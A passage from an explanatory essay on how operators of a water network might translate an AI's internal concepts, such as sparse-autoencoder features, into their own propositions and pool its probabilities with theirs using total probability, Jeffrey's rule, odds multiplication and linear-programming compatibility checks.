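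*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tests the hypothesis that the important difference is between relations and distances, not between small and large scales. It adds a large-scale measure that ignores distances. For each model, it finds the shortest network of links that connects all the items, then counts the links that two models share. All 204 model pairs agreed more than chance would predict, both on neighbours and on these links.

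They then gave less credit for a shared neighbour or link if the two models assigned it different distances. When a 10% difference in distance cut the credit to about 0.39, between 35% and 39% of the original agreement remained. When a 1% difference had about the same effect, less than 6% remained. A stricter test is bound to give lower scores, but the tendency of more capable models to agree more also weakened.

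If two networks agree about which alarms resemble each other, a category in one may roughly correspond to a category in the other, which is encouraging for translation. But the two categories may have different boundaries, so a borderline alarm may belong to one and not the other.

Similar arrangements also don't show what either network represents, as *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues, citing what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If an internal state occurs both with contamination and with harmless changes in the source water, it might represent contamination and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "contamination or harmless change". Finding the same state in a second network would not help decide between these interpretations.

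Most of these comparisons are between AI models, and language models could have picked up human concepts from the human writing they learn from. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero had no such source, because it learned entirely by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can still be predicted accurately from its network's activity.

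### Features that depend on how one looks for them

Translating a concept first requires finding it in the network. A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activity as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Each feature has a direction and, for a given input, an activation that sets how much of that direction to add. Many features are easy to describe, such as one that is active in text about rugby. If these features were the network's real concepts, one would expect to find the same ones each time an autoencoder was trained on that network.

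Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The features changed with the size of the dictionary in several ways:

- Some features split. In earlier work that they cite, a feature for a type of computer code became three, for letters, digits and encoded text.
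- Some were new. A dictionary of 1,536 features contained 657 without a close counterpart in the dictionary of 768, including one for the phrase "make sure".
- Some combined simpler features. A small dictionary might have three colours and three shapes, while a larger one has nine combinations such as "blue square".

For events, splitting is called refinement, and the nine combinations are the common refinement of colour and shape. A new feature is an event that was missing from the agenda.

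Leask and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder on another autoencoder's features. The new autoencoder broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. When they gave a language model the descriptions of a feature's parts, it picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They conclude that no single dictionary size is correct and that the size should suit the task.

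The features also depend on the random numbers that training starts with. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in these numbers. The two shared 42% of their features for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% for the larger Llama 3 8B. With nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of a typical autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others. Many of these were easy to interpret, so any single run misses meaningful features. Paulo and Belrose regard the set of features an autoencoder learns as a "pragmatically useful decomposition", not as a list of the features that the model really uses.

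In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that a feature from one autoencoder reappeared in another about 75% of the time. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, who studied other models and used a stricter definition of a match.

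Removing the unstable features did little harm to the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones. The unstable features were also active less often, and their automatically generated descriptions mentioned surface details, such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation, more often than those of the stable features did. As a group, the unstable features covered much the same region of the network's space in every run. Different seeds seem to produce different axes for that region, much as one can describe the same position on a map by its distance north and east or by its distance north-east and north-west.

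Stability is a useful check because a convincing description is not enough. When Gerasimov and colleagues applied the method to a GPT-2 network with random, untrained weights, some features' descriptions still scored highly on automatic tests, but few of these features reappeared with another seed.

Some instability may come from concepts that vary continuously. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B represents temperatures, ages, colours and days of the week each along a curved line or surface, with similar values close together. When the researchers gradually moved the model's internal activity from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", its output also changed gradually, so the model uses this arrangement.

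A sparse autoencoder often covers such a curve with features that each respond to a small stretch of it. One run might produce a feature for temperatures around 10 °C, and another run a feature for temperatures around 13 °C. Neither is wrong, but the two runs' divisions of the curve cross, as two sources' partitions can. A group of features is therefore a better candidate for translation than any single feature.

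A more direct test compares features with categories that people have drawn up. O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde (2025), in *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders*, used 16 formal vocabularies from a benchmark about conferences and a list of 174 pairs of matching categories. They gave descriptions of the categories to a small Gemma language model and checked whether matching categories activated similar features. The correlation was only 0.09 or 0.18 for English descriptions, depending on their length. It rose to between 0.20 and 0.39 when they kept only features that were also active for a French or Chinese translation. Stilted descriptions, such as "Author is a SuperClassOf Presenter", may partly explain the weak correlations.

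All of these experiments used models that are small by 2026 standards, and it isn't clear how far the figures apply to larger ones. For now, a sensible precaution is to train several autoencoders with different seeds and dictionary sizes, and to translate only the concepts that recur across them.

### Teaching people an AI's concepts

If an AI's concept matches none of the operators' own, they might learn it instead of translating it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with four leading chess grandmasters.

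They began with positions in which AlphaZero clearly preferred one line of play to another. For each, they looked for a direction v in the network's space such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the network's activity along the preferred line and z⁻ its activity along the rejected one. They chose the v with the smallest sum of absolute values, which keeps most of its entries at zero. Such a direction represents something that the preferred plan has more of.

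They then kept only the concepts that were teachable and new. A concept was teachable if another AI improved by studying examples of it, and new if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. Finally, they looked for chess positions that illustrated each remaining concept.

In one such position, most players would use their rook to continue an attack on the black king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back and regroups on the other side of the board. This is slower, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but warn that any label oversimplifies it.

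The grandmasters first tried to solve some positions, then studied AlphaZero's moves in others that illustrated the same concepts, and finally tried to solve new positions. They found AlphaZero's moves more often in the last stage than in the first. This suggests that people can learn a machine's concept from examples even when no one can put it into words.

This evidence is limited, though, because the experiment had only four participants, all among the best chess players in the world, and some of their improvement may have come from practice. The filter had also removed concepts that another AI could not learn, so the experiment does not show what proportion of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. And the grandmasters learned to choose moves, which is different from learning to judge whether a concept applies.

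Pooling would require judging whether the AI's internal concepts can be translated into the operators' propositions. To test a concept, one could show the operators past alarms in which it was strongly active, alongside similar alarms in which it was not, and then ask them to sort new alarms. If their sorting closely matched the concept's activity in the network, the operators could add the concept to their agenda and assign it their own probability, even if they had no better name for it than "type 7".

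### Why an activation of 0.6 is not a probability

Suppose an AI has a feature for abnormal water, and its activation is now 0.6. This activation is a degree of abnormality, not an event or a probability of 0.6.

One reason is that the scale of activations is arbitrary. If one doubled a feature's activations and halved the length of its direction, the autoencoder would rebuild the network's activity exactly as before, but the 0.6 would become 1.2. Activations can also be far above 1. O'Reilly and colleagues list values from 36 to 80 for one category.

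An activation may also measure degree, uncertainty or a mixture of the two. The value 0.6 might mean that the water is definitely a little abnormal, or possibly very abnormal. Bhalla and colleagues cite research in which the arrangement of a concept's values in a network reflects uncertainty about them.

Gerasimov and colleagues measure how often a feature is active separately from how strongly it activates. In their main experiment, the stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average. One could use this relative frequency as a probability that such a feature will be active on a randomly chosen token, but it doesn't measure how strong the activation will be.

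One can still get an event from an activation by choosing a threshold. Leask and colleagues count a feature as active whenever its activation is above zero, but some autoencoders learn a separate threshold for each feature and set anything below it to zero. The choice can make a large difference to the probability. Suppose one has the feature's activations for 100 past alarms:

| Event | Past alarms in which it was true | Is it true when the activation is 0.6? |
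|---|---|---|
| Activation above 0 | 55 | Yes |
| Activation above 0.5 | 25 | Yes |
| Activation above 0.7 | 10 | No |

Before the next alarm, we can estimate from these frequencies that the three events have probabilities of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.10. Once the AI has computed an activation of 0.6, the first two events are certain and the third is impossible. None of the events has a probability of 0.6 at either stage.

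A single threshold also discards information, since it treats activations of 0.51 and 5 alike. Using several thresholds preserves more of it. In the example, "zero", "above 0 and up to 0.5", "above 0.5 and up to 0.7" and "above 0.7" form a partition whose cells contain 45, 30, 15 and 10 past alarms. But adding cells leaves fewer past alarms in each from which to learn what that cell means.

Thresholds can be misleading for features that respond to only one range of a continuous quantity. If a feature responds most strongly to water at 12 °C, its activation might be 0.6 at both 10 °C and 14 °C. "Activation above 0.5" would then mean that the temperature is within a band around 12 °C, not that the water is warm. It would be better to estimate the temperature from all the features that respond to it, then divide the range at a point that matters to the operators, such as 15 °C.

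Even a well-chosen threshold defines an event about the AI's network, not about the water. Connecting that event with F requires a linking probability, the probability that the water is contaminated given that the internal concept applies.

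## Turning probabilities over internal states into probabilities of propositions

Linking probabilities let operators use an AI's internal concepts even when those concepts only partly match the operators' propositions. Suppose the AI in the water network sorts disturbances into three types that the operators have no names for. Let m₁, m₂ and m₃ be the events that the current disturbance is of type 1, 2 or 3. The AI could identify the type from a full day of readings, but an hour after the alarm it gives m₁, m₂ and m₃ probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The operators need a probability for F, the proposition that the water is contaminated.

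### Adding up over the states

Exactly one of the three events is true, so the situations in which the water is contaminated fall into three groups that do not overlap:

P(F) = P(F and m₁) + P(F and m₂) + P(F and m₃).

By the definition of conditional probability, P(F and m₁) equals P(F given m₁) · P(m₁), and the same holds for the other two terms. Therefore

P(F) = P(F given m₁) · P(m₁) + P(F given m₂) · P(m₂) + P(F given m₃) · P(m₃).

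This is the law of total probability. It requires a partition, so if a disturbance could be of two types at once, or of none, one would first have to define a separate state for each combination.

The formula makes P(F) an average of the links, weighted by the states' probabilities. Tammet and colleagues use the same equation to show that averaging is the correct rule when one of several alternative cases applies and each number being averaged is the probability of the outcome in one of those cases.

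Suppose the links for types 1 and 2 are 0.9 and 0.5, and nobody knows the link for type 3.

| State | Probability | Link to F | Contribution to P(F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| m₁ | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| m₂ | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| m₃ | 0.1 | unknown (0 to 1) | 0 to 0.10 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.69 to 0.79 |

The width of the interval equals the probability of the state whose link is missing. If the AI had given type 3 a probability of 0.6 and type 1 only 0.1, the same gap in knowledge would have left P(F) anywhere from 0.24 to 0.84.

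If the operators' own probability for F is 0.4, an average with equal weights lies between 0.545 and 0.595. Whether the missing link matters depends on the decision. Operators who close the valve whenever the probability exceeds 0.5 can close it without knowing the link, but with a threshold of 0.57 they would need to know more about type 3.

### Jeffrey's rule

Operators can also use the formula to revise their own opinion, by adopting the AI's probabilities for the states while keeping their own links. This is an application of a rule that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed in 1965. When someone's probability for E changes to x, the rule sets the new probability of any other proposition H to

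P′(H) = P(H given E) · x + P(H given not-E) · (1 − x).

*Jeffrey Pooling* (Pettigrew and Weisberg 2025) describes a voter who is 40% sure that a candidate will win and then reads a columnist who puts the chance at 80%. If the voter moves to 60%, Jeffrey's rule gives the matching change in the probability that the candidate's party wins a majority. In the water network, the three states take the place of the candidate winning or losing, and F takes the place of the party winning a majority.

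On this reading, the interval from 0.69 to 0.79 replaces the operators' 0.4, so averaging the two would partly restore an opinion the operators have just given up. Averaging makes more sense when the links come from elsewhere, because the interval and the 0.4 are then separate views.

If the operators themselves hold the links 0.9 and 0.5, their old probability of 0.4 also narrows the interval. It too must have been a weighted average of the three links, so at least one link must be 0.4 or less. The other two are higher, so this must be the link for type 3, which lowers the upper end of the interval from 0.79 to 0.73.

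Jeffrey's rule is correct only if the information that changes the states' probabilities does not change what each state implies about F. Let R be the AI's report. The condition is that

P(F given mᵢ and R) = P(F given mᵢ)

for every state. The law of total probability, applied after the report, gives P(F given R) as the sum of P(F given mᵢ and R) · P(mᵢ given R). Under the condition, one can drop R from the first factor, and what remains is Jeffrey's rule. Philosophers call the unchanged links "rigidity". Ordinary conditioning needs it too. Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, writes that one may condition on a proposition only if one fully believes it and it is "one whose relevance to each proposition is unchanged by the updating". Jeffrey's rule drops the demand for full belief and keeps the other. Without rigidity, as Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010), in *An Objective Justification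 of Bayesianism II*, prove, the rule conflicts with the aim of making one's probabilities as accurate as possible, and that aim requires a different rule.

The condition can easily fail. Suppose the AI favours type 1 because the chlorine level has dropped, and a drop in chlorine makes contamination more likely for every type of disturbance. The operators' 0.9 is then too low for this alarm, because it describes type 1 disturbances in general, including those without a drop in chlorine.

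The operators also need a reason to take over the AI's 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 unaltered. That is reasonable if the AI has all their relevant information. If a repair crew has told them something the AI doesn't know, they should first merge their own probabilities for the states with the AI's, and only then apply the links. Pettigrew and Weisberg ask which merging rule suits this procedure if the order in which one hears from two sources should not matter. Their answer is a rule called upco, or multiplicative pooling:

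P′(E) = P(E) · Q(E) / [P(E) · Q(E) + P(not-E) · Q(not-E)].

The rule turns 40% and 80% into about 73%. It is provably the only rule with this property that also treats both sources alike, changes smoothly, combines two 50% opinions into 50%, and rises with one opinion when the other is 50%.

In their numerical example, a second source gives 0.6 to another proposition, to which the voter gives 0.5. With upco, the voter ends at 0.72 for that proposition whichever source comes first, whereas averaging would give 0.59 in one order and 0.63 in the other. The argument does not cover sources of unequal competence, which it would be wrong to treat equally.

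### Where linking probabilities come from

One way to estimate the links is to count past cases. Suppose a laboratory found contamination in 36 of the 40 type 1 alarms it tested and in 10 of the 20 type 2 alarms. The links are then 0.9 and 0.5. The last link would be missing if no one had ever tested a type 3 alarm. Counts do not depend on anyone's honesty or choice of words. But with so few cases, chance alone gives each end of the interval from 0.69 to 0.79 a standard error of about 0.04. The counts also mislead if staff took samples only when they already suspected contamination, or if the laboratory cannot detect some contaminants.

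Counting also requires deciding which cases are alike. *Coherent Combination of Experts' Opinions* (Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera, 1995) describes an insurance broker whose tables show that 11% of 42-year-olds and 18% of travelling salesmen have a motor accident each year, but give no rate for 42-year-old travelling salesmen. Similarly, records might show contamination in 90% of type 1 alarms and 30% of alarms at station 12, but include too few type 1 alarms at station 12 to give a rate for them.

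The operators can take account of facts that are not in the records, such as a chemical works that opened upstream last month. They can also supply a link where there are no past cases. But they can judge what type 3 implies only if they know what type 3 is, which they may have to learn from examples. The way possibilities are listed and worded can also distort their answers, as it does other judged probabilities.

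The AI's own answers are quick to obtain and cover every state. A capable AI may also adjust them when conditions change, which a table of links from past cases would not do. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI that answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements. If it learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed at "no wind", and people check its answers against another station, a capable AI will stop repeating the gauge's reading and infer the wind from the other measurements.

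But the AI's answers may not be honest, and laboratory results cannot correct its links for contaminants that the laboratory doesn't detect. If the AI supplies both the states' probabilities and the links, the operators have simply accepted its probability for F in two steps. The separate steps are still useful because someone can compare each link with past cases.

It is reasonable to use counts where there are many cases and judgement where there are few. If the operators put the link for type 3 at 0.2 and the AI puts it at 0.6, P(F) lies between 0.71 and 0.75 for any link between those two values. This narrower range depends on the assumption that the true link lies between their answers.

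### When one state covers two situations

A link can be accurate for years and then fail without any change in the AI. Suppose type 1 covers two situations that the AI's network does not distinguish. In one, polluted water flows back into the main from a factory, and the water is always contaminated. In the other, a surge in pressure stirs up sediment, and the water is contaminated half the time. The link for type 1 depends on the mix:

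| Share of backflow | Share of sediment | Link for type 1 | P(F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.9 | 0.69 to 0.79 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.2 · 1 + 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.6 | 0.51 to 0.61 |

If the city fits valves that prevent most backflow, the mix may move from the first row to the second. Given the same readings, the AI will still give type 1 a probability of 0.6, and operators who still use the old link will still calculate 0.69 to 0.79. Their interval does not overlap the one for the new mix, because it allows for the missing link but not for an error in a link that everyone thought they knew. Someone who doesn't know the mix could say only that the link for type 1 is between 0.5 and 1, which leaves P(F) anywhere from 0.45 to 0.85.

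One can detect the change by checking the links against held-out alarms, which played no part in estimating them. This is a version of what Dawid and colleagues call frequency calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated in this sense if, in the long run, events given a probability of 0.9 occur 90% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. For links, one groups the held-out alarms by the type that the AI finally settled on and compares the share of contaminated cases in each group with that type's link. If type 1 has a link of 0.9, about 9 of 10 new type 1 alarms should be contaminated. If the link still holds, six or fewer would be contaminated only about 1.3% of the time. Smaller changes take more alarms to detect, about 150 for a fall from 0.9 to 0.85.

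The held-out alarms must be recent. A random tenth of the old records will have the old mix of 80 to 20, so the link will pass the test however much the network has changed since. The test must also check each state's link separately, because a fall in one link can cancel a rise in another in the overall figures.

When a link fails, one can replace it with the newly observed share, which Dawid and colleagues call recalibration. This works until the mix of the two situations changes again. A more lasting repair is to find an observable difference between them, such as a fall in pressure before backflow, and give each its own link.

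### From an AI's words to a fixed list of states

So far the AI has given a number for each state. It may instead describe the situation in a paragraph, and someone then has to decide which state the paragraph supports. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) examines this step in a proposed system for decisions such as who qualifies for unemployment benefit. The system uses a language model to read the applicant's documents and a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables with conditional probabilities attached, to reason about the case. Experts fix the variables in advance, including employment status, income, residence and contribution record.

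Words and variables do not correspond one to one. A document may reveal that someone is unemployed through an explicit statement, a description of how the person spends the day, or a bank statement. The same phrase can be evidence about different variables in different contexts. Some concepts that matter to an institution are continuous, or depend on value judgements that a yes-or-no variable can't capture.

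Mistakes at this step can reverse a link. Leonelli warns that a program may miss the relevant language so systematically that it assigns a condition a higher probability when the text shows no sign of it. Suppose that operators who find contamination write only "see laboratory file", while those who rule it out explain at length why the water is not contaminated. A program that searches for the word "contaminated" would then treat its absence as evidence of contamination. The network's structure would not reveal this error, but a comparison with laboratory results could.

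Leonelli's system has one safeguard. If the language model is confident that an applicant is unemployed but also finds weak signs of a regular income, the network detects that the two fit badly together and prompts the model to re-examine the evidence about income. This catches readings that conflict with each other, but it doesn't catch misreadings that are consistent with each other.

The system also treats the language model's reading as "virtual evidence", which shifts a probability without setting it to 0 or 1. Suppose the operators give type 1 a probability of 0.2, and the AI's text points to type 1 in 80% of the alarms that are of type 1 and 20% of those that are not. Text pointing to type 1 is four times as likely if the disturbance is of type 1, so it multiplies the odds by four, from 1:4 to 1:1, and raises the probability to 0.5. Treating the text as certain would raise it to 1.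 Leonelli leaves open how to derive such ratios from the probabilities that a language model gives to words. Perfect calibration would not be enough, because the network needs probabilities conditional on particular values of its variables.

### Updating on the AI's report instead of averaging

Virtual evidence is a small instance of a general alternative to pooling, in which operators treat whatever the AI reports as a piece of evidence, like a sensor reading, and condition on it:

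P(F given R) = P(R given F) · P(F) / P(R).

In *Support for Geometric Pooling*, Baccelli and Stewart (2020) call this supra-Bayesianism and describe it as the accepted ideal for learning from others. It does not require the AI's concepts to match the operators', or its probabilities to be calibrated. An AI that reported 0.9 whenever the water was safe and 0.1 whenever it was contaminated would be perfectly informative to anyone who knew this pattern.

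To condition on the AI's report, the operators need to know how probable every possible report is, both if the water is contaminated and if it is not. If the AI gives its three probabilities in tenths, there are 66 possible reports. If a laboratory technician also gives a probability in tenths, there are 726 combinations, and the operators must also judge how the two sources' errors are related. Pettigrew and Weisberg accept that people should condition when they can, but note that people often lack the necessary probabilities or the time to calculate with them. When rigidity holds, Jeffrey's rule gives the same answer with much less work, provided the operators first get the states' probabilities by conditioning.

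Strong assumptions can also simplify pooling. Suppose two sources start from the same prior probability, are well calibrated, and have evidence that is independent both given that F is true and given that it is false. Tammet and colleagues show that one should then multiply the sources' odds and divide by the prior odds. The prior here might be the share of all alarms that involve contamination. The table below applies several methods to the operators' 0.4 and the AI's interval from 0.69 to 0.79.

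| Method | Probability of F |
|---|---|
| Replace the 0.4, by Jeffrey's rule | 0.69 to 0.79 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.545 to 0.595 |
| Multiply odds, prior 0.5 | 0.60 to 0.71 |
| Multiply odds, prior 0.2 | 0.86 to 0.91 |

With a prior of 0.2, even the operators' 0.4 is evidence of contamination, because something must have raised it. Averaging the two reports cannot take this into account. In *Updating on the Credences of Others*, Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) object that averaging keeps the result between the two reports and so rules out "synergy", in which two opinions reinforce each other. The choice of pooling method matters more here than the missing link does.

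Averaging can be consistent with conditioning. *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling* (Romeijn, 2020) shows that one can always write an average with one other source as an update, and works out what the person must believe for the two to agree. Operators at 0.4 who plan to give the AI equal weight must expect its probability to be 0.4 on average. They must also think the AI is about 1.8 times as likely to report 0.69 if the water is contaminated as if it is not. Operators who know that the AI tends to give high numbers do not meet the first requirement, so they should not average.

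The conflict is much harder to avoid when two sources share a prior but have different evidence. Suppose a city official would adopt either the AI's probability or the operators' if that were the only one they heard, but plans to average the two after hearing both.

1. The AI reports 0.7. Before hearing from the operators, the official's probability is 0.7, so the official must expect to end at 0.7 on average.
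2. The final figure will be half of 0.7 plus half of the operators' number. The official must therefore expect the operators' number to be 0.7 on average.
3. The same reasoning applies if the operators report first, so each number must be the expected value of the other. This is possible only if the two are always equal.

This is a special case of a result by Dawid and colleagues, who also allow the average to include the prior. They prove that the weights on the two sources and the prior cannot all be positive, though a negative weight can work. In one case, the correct formula adds the two reports and subtracts the prior, which would otherwise be counted twice. Reports of 0.5 and 0.4 with a prior of 0.2 then give 0.7.

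Richard Bradley argued in 2018 that averaging is compatible with conditioning only if the experts always agree. In *Resolving some contradictions in the theory of linear opinion pools* (2020), Dawid and Mortera found a mathematical error that invalidates Bradley's main result. According to Baccelli and Stewart, it is still true that with a common prior, averaging with strictly positive weights cannot match conditioning except in trivial cases. This conclusion depends on the common prior, an assumption that Romeijn suggests may be unrealistic. It is a strong assumption for an AI and its operators, because they learned about water in very different ways.

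Baccelli and Stewart also show that geometric pooling can match conditioning where averaging fails. Suppose the three types start out equally probable, the operators learn that the disturbance is not type 3, and the AI learns that it is not type 2. Together they know that it is type 1. Geometric pooling gives type 1 a probability of 1, because a zero from either side rules a type out. An equally weighted average gives type 1 only 0.5 and gives 0.25 to each of the other two, although one side knows that type to be impossible. Letting a single zero rule out a type is dangerous, however, if either side can report zero by mistake.

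People also tend to underweight evidence from other sources. In *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon et al., 2026), participants learned about an urn partly from balls they drew and partly from balls a partner drew. They responded less to the partner's draws than to their own, even when they watched the partner draw, so distrust of the partner's word cannot be the main reason. An experiment with 4,489 people in Britain and the United States also found a weaker response to the partner's information. The partners were human, and people may treat an AI's evidence differently. But operators who update by intuition could well adjust their probabilities too little, and a written calculation would at least make explicit the weight they give the AI.

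## Checking whether both sets of probabilities fit one distribution

Suppose the operators of the water network give contamination (F) a probability of 0.3, and the AI gives 0.2 to one of its internal states. These probabilities may not conflict, because they are for different events. Two sources are compatible if a single probability distribution on their common refinement reproduces every probability that either gave. If no distribution does, the sources disagree, or someone has misunderstood how their events are related.

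### The condition for two sources

Let P be the operators' probabilities and Q the AI's, each covering an algebra of events. The classical paper on whether one distribution can extend both is Guy (1961), *Common extensions of finitely additive probability measures*. Cardona, Mejía and Uribe-Zapata (2025), in *Finitely additive measures on Boolean algebras*, prove the exact condition. A common extension exists if and only if

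P(A) ≤ Q(B) whenever an event A in the operators' algebra lies inside an event B in the AI's.

This is necessary because any distribution R that reproduces both sets of probabilities has R(A) = P(A) and R(B) = Q(B). Every situation in A is also in B, so R(A) cannot exceed R(B), and therefore P(A) cannot exceed Q(B).

The same limit implies that Q(B) ≤ P(A) whenever B lies inside A, because not-A then lies inside not-B, so 1 − P(A) ≤ 1 − Q(B). An event in both algebras must therefore have the same probability in each.

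Suppose the AI's state m₁ occurs only when the water is contaminated, so its link to F is 1. Then the probability of m₁ cannot exceed the 0.3 that the operators assign to F.

| Cell | If the AI gives m₁ 0.2 | If the AI gives m₁ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| F with m₁ | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| F without m₁ | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Not F | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If m₁ has a probability of 0.2, one distribution can fit both sources, and it must give F without m₁ a probability of 0.1. If m₁ has a probability of 0.5, no single distribution fits both sources, because F without m₁ would need a probability of −0.2, and probabilities can't be negative.

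The condition applies to whole algebras, so the first step is to work out the other probabilities that each source's numbers imply. In an earlier example, the operators gave 0.2 to a real change in the water and the AI gave 0.3 to the water not being contaminated. Neither event lies inside the other, so comparing 0.2 with 0.3 doesn't show whether the two sources conflict. But the operators' 0.2 implies 0.8 for a false reading, which lies inside "not contaminated". The AI gives "not contaminated" only 0.3, so no single distribution fits both sources.

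### Why the condition is sufficient

With finitely many cells, one can treat finding a common distribution as a transport problem. Each of the operators' cells must send out exactly its probability, and each of the AI's cells must receive exactly its own. Probability may move only between cells that overlap. A plan that meets these conditions is a common distribution, in which the amount moved between two cells is the probability of their overlap.

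*Couplings and Matchings* (Koperberg, 2022) proves a finite version of Strassen's theorem. Such a plan exists exactly when P(U) ≤ Q(N(U)) for every set U of the operators' cells, where N(U) consists of all the AI's cells that overlap at least one cell in U. This is the condition above in another form, since N(U) is the smallest event in the AI's algebra that contains U.

Koperberg first shows that we can close routes until no loops remain, without breaking the condition. At least one cell then has only one route left, so its whole amount must go that way. Koperberg sends that amount, removes the cell and repeats the procedure with the rest.

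For example, suppose m₁ can occur only with contamination, m₂ with contamination or a harmless change, and m₃ with a harmless change or a false reading. The table shows each cell's probability in brackets.

| | m₁ (0.1) | m₂ (0.4) | m₃ (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination (0.2) | 0.1 | 0.1 | impossible |
| Harmless change (0.5) | impossible | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| False reading (0.3) | impossible | impossible | 0.3 |

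There are no loops here, so we can start with m₁, whose 0.1 must come from contamination. The other 0.1 of contamination must go to m₂, and the remaining 0.3 of m₂ must come from harmless change. The rest can be filled in the same way, and all the totals match, so the sources are compatible.

Koperberg also gives a version of the theorem that measures how far the two sources conflict. If P(U) never exceeds Q(N(U)) by more than ε, some distribution matches both sets of probabilities while putting at most ε on overlaps that are supposed to be impossible. When the AI gives m₁ 0.5 and the operators give F 0.3, the smallest such ε is 0.2. So if both numbers are right, m₁ must occur without contamination with a probability of at least 0.2, and the probability of F given m₁ is at most 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, rather than 1.

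### Bounds on events that neither source assessed

Compatible sources usually leave some probabilities open. Suppose the operators give 0.7 to A, the proposition that the water has changed, and the AI gives 0.6 to B, the proposition that the disturbance travels with the flow. Neither has assessed "A and B". If its probability is x, the rest of the table follows:

| | B | Not B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
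| A | x | 0.7 − x | 0.7 |
| Not A | 0.6 − x | x − 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

No entry can be negative, so x must be between 0.3 and 0.6. Every value in that range gives a valid distribution, and choosing one requires a further assumption, such as independence, which would give 0.42.

Cardona and colleagues also derive a rule for adding one event to a single source's algebra. The new event's probability can be anything from the probability of the largest assessed event inside it to the probability of the smallest assessed event containing it. In the transport example, contamination contains m₁ and lies inside "m₁ or m₂", so under the AI's numbers its probability can be anything from 0.1 to 0.5. If the operators assess only F, the two sets of probabilities are compatible exactly when the operators' number falls in this range.

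### Checking larger cases with a linear program

When there are many events, a computer can do the check. According to *Reassessing Accuracy Rates of Median Decisions* (2017), the method goes back to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who called the underlying result the "fundamental theorem of probability".

1. List the cells of the common refinement, leaving out impossible overlaps.
2. Give each cell an unknown probability of at least zero, and require the unknowns to add up to one.
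3. For each reported probability, add an equation that sets the total over the event's cells equal to the reported number.
4. Ask a linear-programming solver whether any solution exists. If one does, the sources are compatible.
5. To bound an event that nobody assessed, find the smallest and largest totals its cells can have.

*Reassessing Accuracy Rates of Median Decisions* applies the method to the event that two other events are both true or both false. For A and B above, the probability of this event is x + (x − 0.3), which ranges from 0.3 to 0.9.

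A linear program can also include links that are not 0 or 1. A link of 0.9 from m₁ to F becomes the equation "probability of both F and m₁ = 0.9 × probability of m₁". In the previous section's example, the AI's probabilities and the known links put the probability of F between 0.69 and 0.79, so the program has no solution once the operators' probability of 0.4 is included. If a source gives a range instead of a number, two inequalities replace the equation.

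When there is no solution, one can measure the conflict by the guaranteed betting profit that Andrews and Sarkar used for stock forecasts. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, finds it with another linear program. If F has 0.3 and m₁ has 0.5, a bettor can stake half a unit on F and half a unit against m₁:

profit = 0.5 · (F − 0.3) − 0.5 · (m₁ − 0.5) = 0.1 + 0.5 · (F − m₁),

where F and m₁ count as 1 if true and 0 if false. Since m₁ is never true without F, the profit is at least 0.1. Moving each number by the same 0.1, to 0.4, would remove the clash. In a case with dozens of reports, the bets with non-zero stakes identify a set of numbers that cannot all be right.

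Andrews designed the check for a single model's answers, and suggests keeping the model in one role because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should be consistent. Similarly, the operators and the AI can assign conflicting probabilities without either being irrational. But an AI that adopted both conflicting sets would be open to a guaranteed loss.

The time this check takes grows manageably with the number of cells, but each yes-or-no variable can double that number, so twenty variables can produce 1,048,576 cells. *Compatibility of subsystem states* (Butterley, Sudbery and Szulc, 2005) cites a proof by Itamar Pitowsky that a general form of the problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast in every case.

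### Why checking pairs is not enough for three sources

Suppose three valves are each either open or closed. The operators are certain that exactly one of valves 1 and 2 is open. The AI is certain that exactly one of valves 2 and 3 is open, and a contractor is certain that exactly one of valves 1 and 3 is open. Each source considers its two possible arrangements equally likely.

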